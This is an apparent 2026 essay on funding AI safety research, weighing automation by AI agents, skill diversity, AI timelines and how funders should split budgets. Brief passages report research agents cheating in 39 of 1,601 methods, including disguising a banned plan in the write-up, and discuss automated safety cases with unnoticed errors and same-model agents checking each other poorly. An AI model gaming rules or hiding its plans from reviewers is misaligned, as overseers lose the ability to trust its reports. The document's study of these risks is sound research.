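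The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled those the original authors had started with. But the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too quickly and settled for something weaker. In the personas project, an agent that had planned 42 hours of exploration chose its approach after five hours. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents their drafts weren't good enough and identified many of the faults the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

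Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so a larger computing budget would probably not have fixed these papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its credit in just over two days but failed in much the same ways.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days, so the study doesn't show how a person would have done.

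### Can AI judge research?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly. Ten experimental safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was much better than the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most other models did about as well as guessing.

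This supports the reply, but human judgement was less reliable than the 77% suggests. Baig and colleagues found that the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, close to chance, before discussion and filtering. The AI models therefore did worse than people on a set of cases where people tended to agree.

The test also provides little evidence of how well a model judges unfashionable research. Its judges were experimenters recruited through MATS and Constellation, an AI safety research centre, so a model could score badly because it correctly rated an approach they disliked as promising. A funder that relied on a model trained to pass this test might reproduce the preferences that had narrowed the field.

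People's advantage may not last long. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals answered different questions. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked Claude models to suggest a better next step. The company's best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly and used another Claude model as the judge.

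### Do AI researchers all have the same ideas?

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents mostly settled on similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique already in the literature. For power seeking, 95% used the same family of training methods. The variety of ideas fell slightly over time while scores kept rising, so uniformity did no visible harm on these tasks. The agents could also switch together when another method did better.

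When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In open-ended tests of behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

The human ideas scored only 36 and 41 for novelty, slightly below the agents' ordinary winners. This is evidence against the view that people will supply the originality, even if one doubts that a language model can recognise it. But all 28 researchers had already published on these failures, so they had probably read much the same papers as the agents. The experiment didn't test what a physicist or an economist would have proposed.

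Similar ideas are more dangerous when nobody can check the answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could produce a convincing case that a system is safe, with errors in it that neither people nor agents notice. Agents that share a model and training data may also make more similar mistakes than human researchers do. A second agent built on the same model would then be a poor check on the first.

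Research outside AI safety is mixed on whether AI makes work less varied. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) cites studies in which AI help made individual stories more creative but made a group's stories more alike, and made brainstormed ideas less varied. But it describes the agents it tested on social science as "methodologically diverse". *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) is more pessimistic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the evidence that models' open-ended answers are alike.

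In the earlier example of two methods, suppose AI agents add the equivalent of 200 researchers to the original 100 people, and all the agents use method A. The chance of success is 0.60 if the people also use A, and 0.72 if they all use B. But if the agents can use B too, someone could assign some of them to it and again reach 0.72. That takes only a few people who know B well enough to see that it is worth trying and to check the results, rather than 100. So AI may reduce the number of specialists the field needs in each discipline without reducing the number of disciplines it needs.

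### What the companies report

AI companies' own figures suggest that automation is moving fast. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude does not yet work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

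These figures are self-reported. Anthropic based the 26% on internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. OpenAI has advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on its models' safety does not mention this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies.

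Estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work vary widely. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude as without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess of 1.55 times. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, calculated that the gain must be more than twofold if the extra code is as good as the old, but some of his colleagues disagree.

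None of these figures covers safety research alone. Anthropic used about 6% of its research computing for safety in one week of July 2026, so a company-wide average could rise quickly even if safety work changed little. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking whether automation speeds up AI's capabilities more than its safety, which would be much more useful to a funder than a company-wide average.

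### Which skills will lose value?

| Skill | Evidence from 2026 | Likely change in value |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and running experiments | Agents did nearly all of it in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Falls soon |
| Fixing a failure that has good benchmarks | Agents beat the best human ideas on seven failures | Falls soon |
| Suggesting first hypotheses | Agents' ideas resembled the original authors' | Falls somewhat |
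| Choosing between proposals | Best model 60%, researchers 77% | Holds for now |
| Abandoning a failed approach for a better one | Agents did this badly on both open questions | Holds for longer |
| Finding failures that nobody has measured | No direct test | Probably holds |

The skills at the top of the table, which are the most common in the field, may lose value first. Most of the technical teams MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected something similar.

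Mathematical training may also become less valuable. Proof-checking software such as Lean can determine definitively whether a proof is correct, so AI systems can practise writing proofs much as Chen and colleagues' agents practised on benchmarks. It is harder to score judgements about which theorems would matter and whether their assumptions describe real AI systems. Economists may gain the most from AI that does the engineering, since they could test their ideas on language models without first spending years learning to program them.

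People will also have to check that the agents follow the rules. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, including attempts to disguise a banned plan in the write-up. Security researchers have experience with adversaries who hide what they are doing, and may be needed more as agents get better at it.

### Fellowships, senior time or computing?

Open Philanthropy spent an average of $218,000 per PhD fellow. At Chen and colleagues' rate, that would pay for about 1,450 hours of experienced researchers' time, or roughly a day a week from four people for a year. The same money could instead cover 227 full runs of Chen and colleagues' five agents, not counting the cost of experiments, or the model credit for 72 attempts at an open question like those Kirgis and colleagues set, though 72 papers as weak as the first two would be worth very little.

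Computing is therefore the best use of money where a good benchmark exists and someone competent will check the results. Elsewhere, paying for senior academics' time looks better. A funder could pay economists, physicists or cognitive scientists to identify failures the field hasn't measured, design tests for those failures and review what the agents produce. They already have the expertise, so the money would help even if transformative AI were only two or three years away. The main difficulty is that well-known professors are busy, and $150 an hour may not persuade them to take part.

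Fellowships that mainly produce more fast experimenters are now hard to justify. The case for funding training is stronger in disciplines with few people in AI safety, because today's senior academics will eventually need successors if AI timelines turn out to be long. But it isn't clear that good judgement requires a doctorate. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Students may also learn judgement partly by running experiments that fail, and they could miss this if AI agents run all their experiments.

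A funder could reduce the risk by having fellows assess AI-written research in their own discipline from the first year. The fellows would practice the part of research that agents still do badly, and the funder would get some useful work well before 2031.

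## How should money be divided between urgent work and long-term variety?

A student who starts a doctorate this autumn could have decades of useful work after graduating, or none, depending on when transformative AI arrives. Funders can't know the date, so they have to divide their money between scenarios. The probability of each scenario matters, and so does its leverage, which is how much good a given amount of money or work does if that scenario comes true. A funder can reasonably spend most of its money on an unlikely scenario if the leverage is high enough.

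### The case for planning on an early arrival

Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015) that scenarios in which advanced AI comes soon deserve more effort than their probability alone would justify. At the time, almost everyone agreed that it was much more likely to come late. People have a better idea of what will help if AI comes soon, because less will have changed by then. Only those already working on the problem can help in that case, whereas a late arrival leaves time for many others to join. Because research has diminishing returns, an extra year of work does more good when less work will be done in total.

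His first model puts these reasons into a formula. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumed, each doubling of the resources spent on it adds roughly the same chance of solving it. One more unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will ever receive. The value of extra work on the early scenario, relative to the late one, is

(p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

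where 1 stands for early and 2 for late, p is the probability of the scenario and n is how relevant today's work will be to it. His colleagues' median guesses for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Work on the early scenario therefore came out about three times as valuable, even though the late one was four or five times as likely.

Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about growth, that work done today attracts more people, who attract others. A 1% boost to a problem now would then still be a 1% boost when the solution is needed, so the comparison depends only on how much work each problem has already had, and no longer on the total future work. His colleagues' median guess was that the late problem had received three times as much, so the ratio of early to late value was 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. This made late work about one and a half times as valuable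 as early work. He thought the truth lay between the two models.

With the lowest guess for every ratio, the first model makes early work about an eighth as valuable as late work, and with the highest guesses, about 150 times as valuable. "Soon" meant within 20 years, so his early period runs until 2035, and a doctorate begun in 2026 would finish with several years of it left. His reasoning can apply to shorter periods too, but his numbers don't show that funders should concentrate on the next three years.

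In a 2026 reply to an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued more directly that most people, or at least most of the field's talent, should focus on short timelines. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. Like Cotton-Barratt, he thought early scenarios were more neglected and easier to plan for. He also thought that they were riskier, so most efforts to reduce the risk could achieve more, and that people reason better about situations close to their own.

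Greenblatt also expected work aimed at short timelines to be useful if timelines turn out to be long, and thought that work aimed at long timelines was, in practice, less likely to be useful if they turn out to be short. For skill diversity, this is probably the most important of his reasons. If he is right, a field that prepares for AI to arrive early loses little if it arrives late. That seems plausible for research results and general experimental skill. But people who spend three years testing language models do not learn cryptography that way, so the field would start any longer period with the same mix of skills it has now.

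### The case for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay Forethought published in March 2026, Ord argues that nobody should have short or long timelines, because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to rule out either. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it will take between three and 100 years. Even forecasters known for short timelines are very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave 2030 as his median for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

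Ord split Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the next term because it is the most likely would ignore scenarios with a combined probability of 65%.

The later AI arrives, the less the world will resemble today's. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models and no transformers, the design behind most of them. By 2035 other companies might lead, China might make its own advanced chips, and governments might be willing to pass laws that they would now reject. He concludes that people who take long timelines seriously should be more open to approaches that wouldn't work today and less attached to those tailored to current conditions. Although he doesn't put it in these terms, his argument supports skill diversity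 as well as patience, because a field trained only on today's models would be badly placed if the technology changed again.

He still recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI safety are strongly hedged against it, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on it. He isn't sure, because nobody has a full picture of what they are doing. If he is right, Cotton-Barratt's second model now gives a very different answer, because it depends on which problem has had more work, and the early scenario may no longer be the neglected one, as it was in 2015.

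### Why funders and researchers might choose differently

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare how much leverage work has if AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They find that work to stop AI systems from taking control has the most leverage if full automation is two to ten years away. Direct work does best at the shorter end of that range and funding at the longer end. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start immediately, while money is harder to use well when there is little time to launch organisations or train people.

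They also multiply two quantities that funders might consider separately: how much an effort reduces the risk of a takeover, and how good the future would be without one. If the future is worth 50% more in the 2035 scenario, cutting the risk by one percentage point in that scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Taylor's estimates imply that the future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one, and MacAskill's imply 1.54 times. Both thought that if advanced AI arrived very early, a few people could seize power more easily, while a very late arrival would give authoritarian governments more influence.

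These multiples are weak evidence. Taylor describes several of her inputs as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill's figures for the value of the future are about a quarter of hers. They acknowledge that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They also don't account for how likely each date is, so the range of two to ten years describes leverage, not a recommended budget split.

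Forethought's advice to funders relies more on the claim that large sums are hard to spend quickly. Forethought is considering tens of billions of dollars, while Coefficient Giving expects to spend about $1 billion on AI safety this year. Even at that scale, Coefficient has struggled to find promising applicants for much of what it wants to fund, and its quick grant to Resolution mostly funded people who were already experienced. So the largest funder, at least, will probably run out of people to fund for urgent work before it runs out of money.

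Waiting could also give funders more money. Taylor and MacAskill estimate that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If its resources kept growing at that rate from 2027 to 2035, they would increase two- to sixfold. That is a long time to extrapolate, and much of the recent growth came from the value of AI companies, which could fall. In a later scenario, funders might also be able to hire many AI workers. But they can't hire specialists nobody has trained, whether to do the research or to check the AI workers' output.

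### Dividing a budget

To see how probability, leverage and diminishing returns combine, suppose there is a 0.3 chance of short timelines, with leverage 2, and a 0.7 chance of long ones, with leverage 1. Leverage here includes factors such as higher risk or better information about what will help, but not neglect, which the calculation accounts for separately.

If every dollar does as much good as the one before, a dollar for short timelines is worth 0.3 × 2, or 0.6, and a dollar for long timelines is worth 0.7 × 1, or 0.7. All the money should then go to long timelines, but if the leverage of short timelines were 2.4 instead of 2, it should all go to short ones.

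If returns are logarithmic, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. If x is the share of the budget for short timelines, the total good is 0.6 × ln(x) + 0.7 × ln(1 − x), plus a constant. The total is highest when x is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7), or 46%. Raising the leverage of short timelines to 2.4 increases their share to only 51%.

Small errors also do little harm on this assumption. Giving short timelines 30% instead of 46% would hurt a funder as much as losing about 6% of its budget, while giving them 80% would be like losing 24%. So the funder can manage without a precise forecast as long as it avoids a very lopsided split.

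Logarithmic returns can't be quite right either, because they make the first dollar in an empty area almost infinitely valuable, even where research needs a critical mass of people.

### When other funders have already spent

The 46% is the best split for all funders' money combined, but a single funder should also consider what the others are doing. Suppose the others already spend $80 million on short timelines and $20 million on long ones, and a new funder arrives with $10 million. Its first dollars would be worth 0.0075 per million on short timelines (0.6/80) and 0.035 per million on long ones (0.7/20). Even its last dollar would be worth about three times as much on long timelines, so it should spend all $10 million there. It should fund short timelines only if it had more than about $73 million.

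The newcomer might have shorter timelines than this. The table changes only the probability, keeping the leverage and the 80 and 20 from other funders the same.

| Chance of short timelines | Best share of all the money for short timelines | Best use of the newcomer's 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | All 10 to long |
| 50% | 67% | All 10 to long |
| 60% | 75% | 2.5 to short, 7.5 to long |
| 70% | 82% | All 10 to short |

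A funder who agreed with Greenblatt that there was a 50% chance within five years, and counted that as short, should therefore still put all its money into long timelines if the rest of the field had already divided its money this way. That would make the field as a whole more balanced, so the field can need variety without each funder needing a varied portfolio. A small funder's grants barely change how crowded an area is, so its best option at the start usually remains its best option until the money runs out.

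This reasoning doesn't work for a funder as large as Coefficient Giving. Its own spending determines how crowded most areas are, so it has to diversify. It could also undo a small new funder's choice. If the new funder gave money to long-term work and Coefficient responded by moving the same amount of its own money from long-term work to urgent projects, the new funder would in effect have paid for the urgent projects.

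The 80 and 20 are made-up figures. Funders don't publish their spending by timeline, so each might assume that someone else is paying for long-term work. It would help if the larger funders reported roughly how much of their spending would still be worthwhile if AI came within three years, and how much would be worthwhile only if it took ten. They would also need to report which skills the money supports, because a funder could spend its whole long-term budget on training more people to test language models.

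People can also specialise. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that employees of leading AI companies and people in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. As a simple rule for the field, he tentatively proposes planning for the date by which one thinks there is about a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is early 2029 on Kokotajlo's forecast, as Ord reported it, and around 2033 on Ord's own. A student who begins a doctorate now and finishes in 2031 would miss the first date but not the second, so whether the rule supports funding doctorates depends on which forecast the funder uses.

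### What a five-year wait costs

Ord estimates a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, which is about how long it takes to plan and write a book and for it to have an effect. Another book about AI would therefore keep 80% of the value it would have with no deadline, though Ord once thought it was too late to write one. All else being equal, a five-year project is the better choice if its value before this 20% loss is more than 1.25 times that of an immediate project.

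The discount is much larger on shorter forecasts. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published new estimates for a milestone it calls Automated Coder. An AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Brendan Halstead, one of its forecasters, estimated a 60% chance that AI would reach the milestone by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. If the probability rises steadily between those dates, it reaches about 67% by October 2031, five years from now.

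| Forecaster | What AI would have to do | Chance within about five years | Value left in a five-year project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transform the world | 20% | 80% |
| Greenblatt | Fully automate AI research and development | 50% | 50% |
| Halstead | Replace a company's software engineers | 67% | 33% |

On Halstead's figures, the five-year project would have to be three times as valuable as the immediate one. That is probably too pessimistic, because his milestone should come before transformative AI, and people could still do useful safety research after it. His forecast also assumes that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Even a factor of three doesn't rule out long projects, because, as Ord notes, a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten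 years to produce results, it would still be their best about half the time once they accounted for AI timelines.

The calculation suits a book better than a doctorate, because a book has much of its effect soon after publication, while a doctorate has its effect through the work that follows it. On Ord's forecast, a student who graduates in 2031 has an even chance of at least seven years' work before transformative AI. If it arrived in 2032, the student would have finished in time but done only a year of research after graduating. The discount for training should therefore be somewhat larger than the one in the table, and larger still if AI makes the training obsolete before it becomes transformative. Any valuable research the student does during the doctorate would offset some of this increase.

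Forecasts also change much faster than students graduate. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. A funder that opened fellowships whenever forecasts lengthened and closed them whenever they shortened would have trouble keeping supervisors or applicants. That is a good reason to set a modest budget for slow training and adjust it only when the evidence changes a lot.

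### Useful on either timeline, or easy to stop

Some work would be valuable whenever advanced AI arrives. Forethought gives the example of research aimed at short timelines that also builds a community able to take on other problems later. The same is true of paying an established economist or cryptographer to work on AI safety, which produces useful research within a year or two and gives the field a rare skill to use if there turns out to be more time. Taylor and MacAskill warn, though, against postponing all long-term work. A new discipline or a Chinese AI safety community would take years to build, and waiting until timelines were clearly long would delay it further.

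Work that is useful in both scenarios usually isn't the best choice for either, but it can still be worth more overall. In the budget example, if spending on both starts out equal, a dollar is worth 0.6 on the best short-timeline project and 0.7 on the best long-timeline one. On an all-purpose project that is 60% as good as the best in each scenario, a dollar is worth 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.7), or 0.78, which is more than either. The all-purpose project needs to be only 54% as good to match the long-timeline one.

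But if others have already spent 80 on short timelines and 20 on long ones, the all-purpose project has to be 82% as good, because most of its benefit in the short scenario would go to an area that already has plenty of money. A small funder may then do better to support something of little use in the next three years, such as a doctorate in a discipline the field lacks, and let others pay for the all-purpose work.

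Funders can also limit what they lose by committing money in stages. They can fund a new group of students each year and guarantee each student's full funding. This is better than paying for two years of a doctorate and deciding about the rest later, which would take away the security that lets a student try something risky. At Open Philanthropy's average of $218,000 per fellow, 50 places would cost about $10.9 million. A funder could offer ten places a year for five years and stop early if transformative AI began to look imminent. If it stopped after two groups, it would have committed $4.4 million and could spend the remaining $6.5 million on urgent work, while the 20 students already enrolled kept their funding.

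The drawback of staging, if timelines are long, is that the last class would start four years later and might not graduate until 2035 or 2036. Staging also helps only if the funder gets useful evidence in time to stop. Ord expects most of the uncertainty about timelines to remain until the events happen, and a funder that learned the truth three months beforehand could do little with the $6.5 million. Still, partial evidence would help, and yearly classes would also let the funder learn which disciplines attract good applicants before choosing the next students.

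### How fast should funders spend?

A funder must also choose between spending money now and investing it to spend later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice. In the model, one funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and each year divides it between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research and influence both have diminishing returns. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so additional preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then hardly at all. Given a forecast of when AI will arrive, a program searches for the spending schedule with the highest overall chance of success.

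Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and as much as 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. The 35% rate applied to the years up to 2030, if the median arrival date was 2030 and making AI safe was hard. With less extreme assumptions, the best rate was around 12%. In most cases, the best schedule was 5–15% better than spending only the returns on the funder's investments.

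These rates depend on about 40 inputs, many of them guesses. Cook and Corlouer estimated the available money from a pool of wealth, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. They also assumed that there would always be more projects to fund, each slightly less useful than the last. A commenter suspected that spending so much faster could do harm, for example by giving the movement a reputation for waste. Cook and Corlouer thought the model's biggest weakness was that it poorly handled research that other people would pay for.

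Another reviewer thought that assuming a single funder was reasonable only if one organisation controlled nearly all the money. Otherwise each funder has to anticipate how the others will respond, which makes the problem a game that is much harder to solve. He also found that one result changed with the unit used to measure money, and thought the mistakes made the model's numbers unreliable. The modellers replied that this error did not affect their main results. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a rival model in which recommended spending never exceeds 5% a year, even on aggressive timelines.

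Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the first model to estimate the value of correcting a mistaken forecast. A funder nearly certain of medium timelines could do 40% better by updating to short ones and changing its spending. A funder making the opposite mistake could do 20% better. This suggests that expecting advanced AI too late is worse than expecting it too early, although the estimates have all the weaknesses of the first model.

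Neither exercise directly shows which skills to fund, because Cook and Corlouer treat all research as a single quantity. In their model, a million dollars spent on mathematicians counts the same as a million spent on people who test language models. A funder could accept their advice to spend faster and use the extra money for either. Their model is still a reason not to save a large reserve for when a missing skill becomes important, unless the funder thinks it can hire people with that skill quickly. If it can't, it has to pay for their training years in advance.

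### Do short timelines call for variety too?

Some people argue that short timelines are a reason to diversify. In a 2026 debate about how to spend the field's new money, one contributor wrote that funders who expect AI soon should make "uncorrelated" bets instead of putting everything into one theory of how to make it safe. Given enough time, researchers can try the most promising method first and turn to another if it fails, but with only three years left, they may have to try both at once.

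This is right if one success is enough and the methods fail for unrelated reasons. But the reverse holds when everything has to work. Suppose a safe outcome requires both a way to align AI systems and a way to prevent their theft, and each has a 50% chance of success. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that both succeed is 25%. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be 50%. Variety therefore helps most when people are trying different ways to solve the same problem. When the field needs several solutions at once, it has to staff the work on each one properly.

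A short deadline also leaves less time for an additional method to produce anything. In the earlier example of two methods, with 100 researchers, putting anyone on the second method was worthwhile only if the deadline was at least 3.8 years away. For 600 researchers, roughly the size of the field's technical workforce outside the companies in 2025, the same formula gives a minimum of about eight months. That minimum would rise to nearly two years if the favoured method could absorb three times as many people. A field of 600 can probably support some variety even on quite short timelines, provided that people with the necessary skills are already available.

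*There should be more AI safety orgs* reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that the field needs to grow quickly. Its author expected AI by 2033 or earlier and wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years instead of every four. A handful of existing organisations might manage the slower rate but probably not the faster one, so the field would need new organisations, which could also diversify its bets. The author wanted the growth to come early so that people could build expertise and take on research that takes longer to produce results. But new organisations don't necessarily bring new skills, especially if their founders come from the same training programmes.

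Short and long timelines call for different ways of paying for variety. If transformative AI is three years away, a funder doesn't have time to train a cryptographer from scratch, but it can pay an experienced one to spend those years on AI safety. If transformative AI is 12 years away, the funder can also pay for that cryptographer to take on doctoral students.
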